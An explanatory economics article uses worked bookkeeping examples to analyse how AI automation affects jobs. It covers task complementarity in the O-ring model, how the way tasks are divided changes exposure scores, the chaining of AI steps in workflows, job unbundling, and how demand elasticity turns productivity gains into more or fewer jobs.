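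In a hypothetical job, a worker divides ten hours among five tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds one unit to its quality. Output is the product of the five qualities. Before automation, each task gets two hours, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The firm then automates two tasks at quality 1.8, which leaves the worker three hours and twenty minutes for each of the other three. Output rises to 1.8² × 3.33³, or about 120. The machines' lower quality alone would have cut output by 19%, but the extra time on the other three tasks multiplies it by 4.6. Automation raises output as long as the machines' quality is above 2 × 0.6^1.5, or about 0.93, which is less than half the quality of the manual work.

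If the qualities added up instead of multiplying, output would rise only from 10 to 13.6. Each machine would add 1.8 no matter how many others the firm used. Exposure scores rest on the assumption that tasks are independent in this way.

### What the units mean

Only the ratios in this example matter. The machine is 90% as good as the worker was with two hours per task, and the finished work is worth 3.75 times as much as before. An output of 120 does not mean 120 sets of accounts, and a quality of 1.8 does not correspond to any test result. Measuring time in minutes, and rescaling θ to match, would change every number in the example except the two ratios.

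The 3.75 figure assumes that quality has no upper limit, so it is not a forecast of sales or pay. In the example, a bookkeeper who spends a fourth hour on the bank records improves them as much as in the first hour. Kremer's q, by contrast, cannot exceed 1. If two hours were enough to do each task as well as anyone could, the three remaining tasks would stay at a quality of 2, and automating the other two would reduce output from 32 to about 26. The focus effect can therefore occur only if people would do the remaining tasks better with more time.

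Where extra time doesn't improve quality, the worker can use it to do more work. Coey (2026) describes an economy in which output is limited by whichever is scarcer, the tasks that AI can do or the bottleneck tasks that it cannot. If each set of books in the five-task job needs two hours of each task, and two of the tasks come to take no time, the worker can complete 67% more sets of the same quality.

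Gans and Goldfarb go too far when they conclude that exposure scores "will overstate displacement" wherever tasks are complements. Their model shows how a worker can become more valuable, but the number of workers still depends on demand.

### Lumpy adoption, higher pay and the last task

The table continues the example with machines of quality 1.8. The last column shows how much output would rise, per hour, if the worker had slightly more time.

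| Tasks automated | Hours per manual task | Output | Value of extra time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 70 | 28 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 120 | 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 146 | 29 |
| 4 | 10 | 105 | 10.5 |
| 5 | none | 19 | 0 |

All five tasks are identical, so an exposure score would rate them the same, yet output is highest when only three are automated. The machine is a fair substitute for a worker who has two hours for each task, but a poor one for a worker who has five hours for each of the two that remain. The first of Gans and Goldfarb's three results is that a firm cannot decide task by task what to automate, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next.

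Their second result is that firms automate tasks in groups. Suppose machines have quality 1.8 and each costs 42 units of output to rent. One machine adds only 38 units, so it isn't worth renting, but two add 88 and cost 84, so the firm rents both. If quality were 1.75, even two would add less than they cost. A small improvement, from 1.75 to 1.8, therefore takes the firm from automating no tasks to automating two. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that adoption can jump, in a model based on the order of tasks in a workflow.

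The third result is that labour income can rise. With two tasks automated, an extra hour of the worker's time is worth more than twice as much as before. Pay may not rise in proportion, because it also depends on how many other people could do the remaining tasks. Gans uses the work of Autor and Thompson to explain this in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with problem-solving and client contact. Fewer people qualify for that job, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the most expert task in a job, more people qualify, so wages can fall while employment rises.

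The gain to workers reverses when the last manual tasks are automated. With better machines (quality 3), an extra hour is worth 135 when two manual tasks remain, 81 when one remains, and nothing when none remain. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes the same reversal for a whole economy. The value of labour grows with output as long as some tasks need people, but once machines can do everything, a worker adds only what it would have cost to run a machine instead, which stays flat however much the economy grows.

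### Jobs with few tasks

Imas and Shukla conclude that the number of tasks in a job, which they call its dimensionality, is a risk factor that exposure scores miss. Part of their argument is that if AI automates one task in a job of twenty, a person must still do the other nineteen, but if it automates the only task in a job, the job disappears.

Firms will also invest more in automating narrow jobs, because they have more to gain. Suppose that automating a task costs $10 million for software, training and connecting it to the firm's other systems. The firm can then stop paying the worker's wage if that was the only task the worker still did, but not if nineteen others remain. Imas and Shukla would therefore count a narrow job as at risk even before anyone uses AI in it, if the technology is close to being able to do the work.

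Imas and Shukla compare truckers with management consultants. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long-haul routes the job is mostly driving safely from one place to another, while other people handle loading and logistics. Consultants do research, data analysis, presentations and client meetings, among other tasks, and have much higher exposure scores. Imas and Shukla worry more about truckers, because reliable self-driving would automate the core of their job, whereas AI that drafts slides gives consultants more time with clients.

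The incentive argument is weaker for firms that employ many people in the same job. Suppose twenty clerks each do the same twenty tasks, all equally long. If the volume of work stays the same and the clerks can share it out freely, each task the firm automates saves one post, so it benefits before it can automate the whole job. Trucking is different because the work is hard to share out. A truck whose software does 80% of the driving still needs someone in the cab, so the firm saves little on wages until the software can do the whole trip. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), the economist Luis Garicano calls the point at which AI can work alone the "autonomy threshold" and contrasts cruise control with autonomous driving. Whether work can be shared out may therefore matter as much as the number of tasks.

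Even a strong incentive to automate every task has to outweigh the cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examined computer vision, software that interprets images. It could automate only two of zoologists' tasks, such as identifying species, which take up 13% of their time. But each task involves more than 250 categories, and developing a model good enough to work without a zoologist would cost more than it saved, so partial automation was the better choice. The obstacles can also be organisational. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why AT&T, the American telephone company, took nearly a century to automate connecting calls, although telephone operators had among the narrowest office jobs.

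### Counting the tasks that matter

Truckers and consultants are also hard to compare because they face different technologies. The best-known exposure scores measure exposure to language models. MIT Sloan reports that the highly exposed jobs held by transport workers without a college education include clerks, freight agents and dispatchers. We can learn almost nothing about self-driving from a low score for truckers, however many tasks their job involves. A fairer test would compare narrow and broad jobs that face the same technology.

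Such a test needs a count of the tasks that matter, and official lists don't provide one. The website Collab365 counts 29 published task statements for drivers of heavy trucks, one more than O*NET lists for bookkeeping clerks. By that count, trucking is not a narrow job. Imas and Shukla get a different answer because they count only core functions, but they give no rule for deciding what is core. They support their prediction with examples and don't estimate how job losses vary with the number of tasks.

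A job with few tasks is different from a job with many tasks, only a few of which are exposed to AI. A trucker whose only core task is automated has no other core task to do, while a bookkeeper who loses two of five tasks can spend the freed time on the other three.

### Which jobs are multiplicative

Imas and Shukla argue that the tasks in most real jobs combine more like multiplication than addition, citing a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Many office jobs are a mixture. At the bookkeeping firm, a wrong entry spoils the reconciliation and the answers that clients get. Payroll is more self-contained, so a mistake there does not make the rest of the books worthless.

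Even when doing one task better raises the value of the others, one person does not have to do them all. In Kremer's model, each task has a different worker. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, therefore ask how costly it is to take a task out of a job. If the cost is low, AI takes over the task and the job becomes narrower, but if it is high, the worker keeps the whole job and AI improves the work. Garicano lists several things that can keep a job's tasks together, including the need to synchronise actions and the difficulty of judging each task's results separately. He also concedes that there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will survive.

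Having a broad range of tasks may protect some workers at the expense of others. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that keeping a senior job intact can eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A consultant who now makes slides with AI may be doing well because the firm no longer hires a junior analyst to make them.

The focus effect also requires workers to move their time to the tasks where it is most valuable. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), most models assume that they can do so freely. However, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time but did not detectably change their mix of tasks. In a survey reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), AI increased the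 share of working time that users spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, which may be good for workers but does not improve the bottleneck tasks. Workers may also spend the saved time on tasks they enjoy, as Gans (2026) notes in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, and payroll records would not show this. To find out whether focus raises quality, researchers would need to record how long workers spend on each task before and after adoption, and how well they do the remaining tasks. Gans lists both among the data still to be collected.

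### If AI improves at everything

In the model, workers are protected because some tasks stay manual, but AI may be improving at all of them together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Short and long tasks improved by similar amounts. If that pace continued, which Mertens and colleagues treat as a fast scenario, AI would complete most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

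Kremer's multiplication also applies to machines. Suppose AI fails independently on each task and nobody checks its work. With a success rate of 88% to 97% per task, it would finish a five-task job without a failure 53% to 86% of the time, but a twenty-task job only 8% to 54% of the time. A broad job would therefore keep some protection even if no single task in it were safe from automation. At 99.9% per task, though, AI would complete all twenty tasks 98% of the time, and breadth would offer little protection. Human checking can also remove much of that protection before AI becomes so reliable, since one checker may be able to oversee work that used to occupy several people.

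### The last tenth of a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said if AI automates 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans reads the remark as a version of the focus effect. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the day on strategy and understanding what the client wants. But Gans also points out there may be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers doing it.

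In the O-ring model, Amodei's version depends on how well the machines do their tasks and on how much demand grows. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks and nine are automated. If the machines match the worker's old quality, output rises tenfold, because the worker can spend ten times as long on the last task. If they are only 90% as good, output rises 3.9-fold, because the model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together. Below about 77%, output falls below its original level. If each case then takes a tenth of the old work, a firm that wants to keep ten lawyers employed needs ten times as many cases, or clients willing to pay for much more thought about each one.

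Humans may not keep the last tenth of the work, either. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* describes a problem called endogenous automation. Firms have an incentive to automate human work as long as the wages for it are significant, so the scarcity that makes the last task well paid also makes it worth automating. Chess offers a precedent. Coey notes that the best human players assisted by AI beat both the best humans and the best AI playing alone, but only from 2005 to about 2014.

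Lawyers, unlike chess players, are responsible to clients. Garicano argues that AI cannot hold authority in an organisation, partly because someone must be liable when it breaches a contract or harms a third party. If the last tenth of a lawyer's job is taking responsibility, better AI would not remove it unless the law also changed.

Where no such barrier exists, a job could disappear suddenly. A commenter on Imas and Shukla's article pointed out that, by their logic, firms would hold back from automating a broad job until only one task was left, then replace the worker almost overnight. Firms that can share out work among many employees would have reason to automate sooner. But if a job cannot be divided, its pay could keep rising until shortly before it disappeared, so a forecaster could not take rising pay as a sign that the job was safe.

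## How the division of work into tasks changes the forecast

Anyone who counts a job's tasks, or the share of them that AI can do, must first decide where one task ends and the next begins. O*NET's entries for bookkeeping clerks vary widely in how much work they cover. In O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, one entry covers compiling data from cashiers, verifying and balancing receipts, and sending the money to the bank. Another is just "Reconcile records of bank transactions." Each is listed as one task, although the first could easily be three.

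### One job, several scores

At the firm of ten bookkeepers, each of five tasks takes a fifth of the time, and AI halves the time spent on two of them, entering transactions and matching invoices. The table shows the exposure score under the 2023 rubric for different ways of dividing the same work into tasks. In every row, AI saves 20% of the bookkeepers' time.

| How the list divides the work | Score if tasks count equally | Score if tasks count by time |
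|---|---|---|
| Five tasks | 40% | 40% |
| Transactions split into sales, purchases and expenses | 57% | 40% |
| Transactions merged with invoices | 25% | 40% |
| Transactions merged with bank reconciliation | 25% | 20% |

Weighting tasks by time corrects for splitting, because three small tasks together weigh as much as the one they replace. It doesn't correct for merging exposed work with unexposed work. If a list combines entering transactions and reconciling the bank records into one task, AI saves only a quarter of the time on it. That is below the rubric's threshold of half, so the whole task counts as unexposed. If AI did all the transaction entry, the merged task would just reach the threshold, and the time-weighted score would jump to 60%.

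Data on how much working time each task takes are also hard to obtain. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) calculated a share for each of 12,495 tasks from workers' answers about how often they do it. These are shares of working time only if every task in an occupation takes equally long.

Some researchers divide the tasks further. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used an AI model to split each O*NET task into three to seven subtasks, each with a share of the task's time. The model did this only once so that three AI raters would judge identical subtasks, but a single split doesn't show how much a different one would change the scores. Mouchel and colleagues label the whole task according to the subtasks that take up most of a worker's time. Under that rule, the merged task above would count as exposed if entering transactions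 took 51% of its time, but not if it took 49%.

*The atomic structure of work* (2026) divides work into "micro-actions", on the grounds that averaging over larger units hides differences in exposure. But its sequences of actions come from how people describe occupations, not from observing workers, so a finer list can be just as wrong about what workers do as a coarser one.

### What task lists leave out

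Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023, in a passage that Lund and colleagues quote, that it was unclear whether occupations can be entirely broken down into tasks, and that a task list may omit skills that competent work tacitly requires. If task lists did not represent most work properly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues add that task lists also leave out trust, relationships and the order of work. For example, a bookkeeper may know which client always sends receipts late, and may be the person the client blames for a wrong tax return, but neither is an activity that a rater can time.

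The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, doubts that most people could break up their own job into tasks such that automating each one would automate the job. He suggests that the idea seems plausible for other people's jobs because we don't know them as well.

A single task list also covers many different jobs. O*NET OnLine's job titles for bookkeeping clerks include accounts payable clerk, accounts receivable clerk and accounting technician. Someone who handles just suppliers' invoices may do only a handful of the 28 listed tasks. Nearly all of that person's work could be exposed even if the occupation's score is moderate.

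Task lists also go out of date. O*NET has added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, but a score from 2023 is still based on the old list. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* used the task statements from 2019. The College Board's career guide still lists operating typewriters among bookkeeping clerks' tasks. Older lists also can't include new tasks that AI creates, and Danish workers have already reported some of these.

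### Chains of steps

Even a complete and current list would not give the order in which people do the tasks. In the October 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues argue that the order affects which work goes to AI. They model production as a sequence of steps, all of them necessary, where a step is roughly what O*NET calls a task. There are three ways to complete one:

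- manual: a person does it without AI;
- augmented: AI does it and a person checks the result;
- automated: AI does it and passes the result straight to the next AI step, with no check in between.

A chain is a series of steps that AI does, with a check only at the end. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If the data scientist asks AI for the report and lets it fetch the data and build the analysis too, those two steps are automated and the report is augmented. The data scientist still defines the question and presents the findings.

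A chain saves checks, but AI has to get every step right in the same attempt, or the worker must start it again. If q is the probability that AI succeeds at a step, the expected time is

time for a chain = time to prompt AI and check the last step once ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The same formula covers a single augmented step, which is a chain of length one. The next table applies numbers from one of the paper's examples to the data scientist's three middle steps, with times in minutes.

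| Step | By hand | One check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Build the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the data scientist should fetch the data and build the analysis by hand and use AI only for the report, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, the work takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI then builds the analysis, even though a person would take about half as long as AI to do that step on its own.

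The analysis goes to AI because it comes between the data and the report. Chaining only the analysis and the report would raise the total to 39.8 minutes. But a longer chain that starts with the data saves the 25 minutes a person would need to fetch or check the data separately, and AI nearly always fetches it correctly.

Under the 2023 rubric, none of these three steps would count as exposed, since even the report takes more than half as long with AI as by hand. The exposure score would be zero, even though the chain cuts the total time from 39 minutes to 15.6, a saving of 60%. If the three steps were listed as one task, such as "produce a report from company data", the score would be 100%.

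The result depends on how well a person can judge the whole chain by its last step. In the model, four minutes with the report are enough to catch a mistake in the data or the analysis, but a report based on the wrong data can still look good. If a reliable check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would be slower than going step by step. Each new attempt in the model also has the same chance of success, but AI that misunderstood the data once may do so every time.

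### Scattered and clustered steps

The order of steps can determine whether a firm uses AI at all, though an exposure score would be the same for either order. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well (each takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, with a 70% success rate) and two that it does badly (each takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, with a 30% success rate). Using AI for one of the better steps on its own would take 8.6 minutes, which is slower than doing it by hand. If better and worse steps alternate, it is therefore quickest to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two better steps are next to each other, one check covers both, so they take 12.2 minutes with AI instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2.

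Demirer and colleagues measure this scattering with a fragmentation index. It imagines a planner who knows in advance which steps AI will get right at the first attempt. The planner turns each unbroken run of successes into one chain, unless the run is quicker by hand, and deals with every other step separately. The index is the expected cost of that plan when every check takes one unit of time. If no step is quicker by hand than a check, the order of the steps affects the index only through

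q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₘ₋₁qₘ

where m is the number of steps. The larger this sum, the lower the index. For success rates of 70%, 70%, 30% and 30%, the sum is 0.79, but if they alternate it is only 0.63.

Under the same condition, the index is always between 0.25 and 1.25 times the cost of the best possible arrangement. This range is so wide that a workflow with a lower index than another could still cost more, unless the indices differ by a factor of more than five.

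Demirer and colleagues use a simpler version for real data. They count the separate blocks of work that would remain if AI took every exposed step and chained the adjacent ones, then divide by the number of steps. Two of the bookkeepers' five steps are exposed, so their exposure score is 40% regardless of the order. If they match invoices straight after entering transactions, those two steps form one block, which leaves four blocks and an index of 0.8. If they reconcile the bank records in between, all five blocks remain and the index is 1.

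### Why better AI can change little, then a lot

Chains can also make the effects of steady AI progress uneven. The paper illustrates this with two steps that have the same times as the analysis and the report above. AI's general quality is a number α between 0 and 1. AI succeeds at the report with probability α and at the much harder analysis with probability α¹¹, so when α is 0.9, it succeeds at the analysis about 30% of the time.

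When α is below 0.5, a person does both steps in 14 minutes. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI drafts the report, and the total falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it is best to chain the two steps, and the total falls to 4 minutes as α reaches 1. The total doesn't jump at 0.92, but a tiny increase in α saves almost thirty times as much time just above that threshold as just below it.

The O-ring model also predicts that firms automate several tasks at once, but in that model they do so because automating a task frees time for other tasks. In both models, a firm that gained little from the last few AI upgrades could reorganise its work after the next one, and you couldn't tell from its past gains how close it was to doing so.

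### Three tests of the chaining model

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which ones people use it for, and the order of the steps. They used the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and Anthropic's records of Claude use, both of which refer to O*NET tasks. Because O*NET doesn't order the tasks, they had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, arrange each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence.

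Demirer and colleagues used a second dataset in which people recorded the order of the steps. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a research organisation, publishes lists of business processes such as procurement, and working groups from its member firms record the steps in the order they perform them. The sample has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The steps have no AI ratings, so software matched each one to the most similar O*NET task. Only 15% matched closely enough, and the researchers treated the rest as unexposed and done without AI.

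In both datasets, steps done with AI are next to each other more often than chance would produce, as expected if chains exist. In O*NET, the average unbroken run of such steps is 1.45 steps, which is longer than in random reorderings. In the business processes it is 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in random order. Most "chains" are therefore single steps, and chains of three or more, like those in the paper's examples, are rare.

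The model also predicts that people are more likely to use AI for a step if they use it for the neighbouring ones. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations, such as analysing research data as an astronomer or as a statistical assistant. After they allowed for differences between types of occupation or activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. AI use in tasks two places away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

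The most important prediction for forecasters is that, at equal exposure, people use AI less in workflows where the exposed steps are scattered. The data support this for business processes, where a rise of one standard deviation in the fragmentation index was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. For O*NET occupations, the estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant. In a June 2026 summary, Demirer and colleagues still presented the result as true of jobs, but the October version reports it only for business processes. Even there, the estimates range from −0.11 to −0.63, depending on how close a match the researchers require.

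The O*NET tests could show runs of AI use where no real sequence exists, because a language model may put tasks about similar subjects side by side and people may use AI for similar subjects. To check this, Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts, which produced somewhat different orders but the same conclusions. They also tested whether GPT-5-mini could restore the order of 345 shuffled business processes. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs the right way round, compared with 50% for guessing. On records of 215,715 real cases, including traffic fines and hospital treatment for sepsis, it got 79% of all pairs right but only 68% of neighbouring ones.

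The model evidently captures something about how work proceeds, but it gets about three in ten neighbouring pairs wrong, and all three tests depend on which tasks are neighbours. These errors may be why the fragmentation effect is missing from the O*NET data. The Claude records show that people use AI for two adjacent tasks, but not that anyone did both in one request and checked only the second. The tests therefore give stronger evidence that neighbouring steps matter than that chaining is the reason.

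### Redrawing the boundaries of jobs

Those tests take each worker's job as fixed, but over several years a firm can also change which steps belong to which job. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a job's wage rises with the total skill that its tasks require, and the firm pays that wage even while the worker does something easy. A professor wipes the board at a professor's hourly rate. Narrow jobs avoid this waste, but they add hand-offs, in which one worker has to explain to the next what state the work is in:

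cost of a job = total skill × (time for its tasks + time for the hand-off)

Suppose a product needs three tasks, A, B and C. Task A requires skill level 3 and takes one hour, plus three hours to hand over. Task B requires skill level 1 and takes two hours, plus half an hour to hand over. Task C requires skill level 2, takes two hours and comes last. The "Before AI" column below gives the paper's own results. The other two columns extend the example to two cases, one where AI reduces the skill level for A from 3 to 1 and one where AI cuts the time for A to 12 minutes.

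| Jobs | Before AI | A needs less skill | A takes less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 18.5 | 10.5 | 16.1 |
| A and B together, C separate | 18 | 11 | 14.8 |
| A separate, B and C together | 24 | 16 | 21.6 |
| All three together | 30 | 20 | 25.2 |

Before AI, giving A and B to the same person is cheapest, because splitting them would require a highly paid worker to spend three hours on a hand-off. If AI reduces A to a check that needs little skill, the hand-off becomes cheap and the job splits in two. If AI instead makes the skilled worker faster, combining A and B becomes even more attractive.

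The model doesn't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. That depends on skill, time and hand-off costs, which exposure scores don't measure. The model also takes the list of steps as given, so it leaves out work that AI creates or makes unnecessary.

### When a task can leave the job

Garicano and colleagues also focus on the cost of separating tasks, which they call the cost of unbundling. A job is a "weak bundle" if this cost is low and a "strong bundle" if it is high. When AI takes a task out of a weak bundle, it replaces workers only if customers don't buy much more at the lower price. In a strong bundle, the worker keeps a larger share of the revenue.

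In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes three things that strengthen the bundle of tasks in a job. The first is unpredictable demand. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm, which had used a specialised AI model for two years, said that separating routine from delicate enquiries would mean switching between AI and staff too often. The second is that doing one task can make a worker better at the next. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. The third is that each task's results can be hard to judge separately, for example when AI drafts a document and a person signs it.

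By these criteria, payroll at the bookkeeping firm is easy to unbundle because it is regular and self-contained. Answering clients' questions is harder to unbundle because the questions are unpredictable and the person who keeps the books is best placed to answer them. Garicano classifies bookkeeping clerks as a weak bundle and accountants, who interpret tax law for a client and sign audits, as a strong one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by 5% through 2034 and the number of clerks to fall. These are projections, so they can't confirm that the two occupations will diverge.

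Online booking took over travel agents' work of searching for flights and issuing tickets, and the remaining agents moved to planning expensive, personalised trips. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But employment is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom, and some of the rise in average pay may have come from low-paid agents leaving. It is also much easier to tell now which tasks would survive than it would have been in 2000.

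AI can also make jobs easier or harder to unbundle. Gans shows that a machine with standardised connections to other work tends to split a job, while one that needs the worker's knowledge of the context can broaden it. AI that only preserves context, for example by summarising a client's history for whoever answers the phone, can lead firms to regroup tasks without automating any of them.

There are early signs of such regrouping. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, cites an OpenAI finding that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. On Upwork, job posts that involve AI include slightly more tasks than other posts, and more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. Some of these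 combinations may be new simply because posts that require AI skills are likely to include tasks that hardly existed before. Freelance projects are also easier to redesign than permanent jobs.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) found that job advertisements in China increasingly combine technical work with coordination, documentation and compliance. This could mean jobs are becoming broader, or just that employers are adding more standard phrases to the advertisements.

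Regrouping tasks also complicates research on pay. Most studies of AI and wages assume that each job still consists of the tasks it had before AI. Gans shows that this assumption can make exposure appear to raise pay when it actually lowers it, or the reverse, because a skill that barely affected pay in the old job may be the main influence on pay in the new one. The direction of the error depends on whether firms split or combined jobs, so researchers can determine it only by observing how the jobs changed.

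## How demand turns higher productivity into more jobs or fewer

However a firm divides its work into jobs, the number of people it needs depends on how much work customers will pay for. For small changes,

percentage change in headcount ≈ percentage change in output − percentage change in output per worker

If output per worker rises by 5% but total output rises by only 3%, headcount falls by about 2%. Output per worker depends on the technology and how the firm uses it, while total output depends on how much customers buy.

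### From a time saving to a headcount

AI can lead customers to buy more by lowering the price. Let g be the percentage rise in output per worker, s labour's share of the firm's costs, p the pass-through, and e the price elasticity of demand. Assume that wages stay the same, the AI is free, and the price starts out equal to the cost of producing one unit. Then:

- unit cost falls by about s × g, because only the labour part gets cheaper;
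- the price falls by about p × s × g;
- output rises by about e × p × s × g.

Subtracting the rise in output per worker gives

change in headcount ≈ g × (e × p × s − 1)

Headcount rises only if e × p × s is greater than 1, so the break-even elasticity is 1 ÷ (p × s). This equals 1 if labour is the firm's only cost and customers get the whole saving, and is higher otherwise.

At the firm of ten bookkeepers, AI cuts the time needed for a set of accounts by 20%, so output per worker rises by 25%. This is a realistic size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts productivity gains from AI at 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Suppose that pay makes up 60% of the firm's costs and the rest goes on things like rent and equipment. Unit cost then falls by 60% of 20%, or 12%. The approximation is a little inaccurate for changes this large, but there is an exact version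 for a constant elasticity:

bookkeepers needed = 10 × 0.8 × 0.88^(−e)

The last term is the growth in volume when the price falls to 88% of its old level. In the first row of the table, labour is the only cost, and in the second it is 60% of cost. The other two rows keep labour at 60% but each drop one of the favourable assumptions.

| Case | Fall in price | Staff if e = 0.5 | Staff if e = 1 | Staff if e = 2 | Break-even elasticity |
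|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost | 20% | 8.9 | 10 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Labour is 60% of cost | 12% | 8.5 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 1.75 |
| AI costs 5% of the old unit cost | 7% | 8.3 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Firm passes on half the saving | 6% | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |

The break-even elasticity is above one in the last three rows because the firm needs 20% less labour for each set of accounts, but the price falls by less than 20%. Each 1% cut in price therefore has to bring in well over 1% more work.

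Cheaper bookkeeping barely increases sales at businesses that employ their own bookkeepers. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of a builder's costs, making it 20% cheaper reduces the cost of a house by 0.2%. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 2, the builder would sell only about 0.4% more houses. It would keep all its bookkeepers only if it wanted much more bookkeeping per house.

### When elastic demand is not enough

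Imas and Shukla put the threshold between losing and gaining jobs at a demand elasticity of one. In their example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. If the elasticity is above one, sales grow by more than productivity and the firm hires. They relate this to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

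The break-even elasticity is one only if the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per calculator. If labour were 60% of the cost, the price would fall by 54%, not 90%. Demand with an elasticity of 1.5 is elastic, but the firm would then sell only 3.2 times as many calculators and need about three workers. Demand would need an elasticity of almost 3 to keep the number of jobs unchanged.

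The elasticity needed to keep headcount from falling rises with the size of the saving, because labour becomes a smaller part of the cost and leaves less to cut. At an elasticity of 2, the bookkeeping firm's headcount peaks at about 10.4 when AI saves a third of the time. It is back to 10 when AI saves 56%, and down to 4.7 when AI saves 90%. A firm that hired more people after its first AI tools could therefore cut staff after better ones, even if its customers responded to price changes in the same way.

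*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulated labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 it rose by only 0.7 points, and at 8 by 0.3, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI did about a third of the work either way, but firms that could grow used it to fill new positions, while those that could not used it to replace existing staff. In the low-elasticity case, reduced hiring accounted for more of the job losses than layoffs did. These numbers depend on the simulation's setup, so they are a poor guide to how many real jobs are at stake.

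The effect on jobs depends on how easily AI can replace people, as well as on demand. Albrecht's *You are not a horse* divides the effect of cheaper AI into the standard two parts. The substitution effect is the fall in labour per unit of output, and the scale effect is the extra labour that firms need because they sell more. In the bookkeeping example, the substitution effect is the 20% time saving, but a firm can often choose how far to replace labour with AI.

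*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore argues that cheaper work creates jobs only if demand is elastic and AI is also a poor substitute for people. It compares two values, 0.5 and 5, for the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when AI and human work can replace each other more easily. Suppose ten units of AI work and ten units of human work, equally important, produce ten reports, and the amount of AI work then grows tenfold. If customers still want ten reports, the firm needs 5.3 units of human work at an elasticity of 0.5 and none at 5. To keep all ten units of human work in use, customers would have to buy 18 reports at an elasticity of 0.5 and 51 at 5.

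### One firm's customers and the whole market

A firm that cuts its price can win customers from its rivals, so demand for one firm's work is usually much more elastic than demand for the same work across the market. For example, a business may switch bookkeepers to save 12%, even if it would never buy twice as much bookkeeping.

Suppose a town has ten identical firms with ten bookkeepers each, and the market elasticity of demand is 0.5. One firm adopts AI and cuts its price by 12%. Its own elasticity is 4, because clients can switch easily, so its volume rises by 67%. With AI, it needs 13.3 bookkeepers to do that work. The town as a whole buys only about 1% more bookkeeping, since most firms still charge the old price. The other nine firms lose 6% of their work and need 84.3 bookkeepers instead of 90. The town's total therefore falls from 100 bookkeepers to about 98, even though the adopter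 employs about three more.

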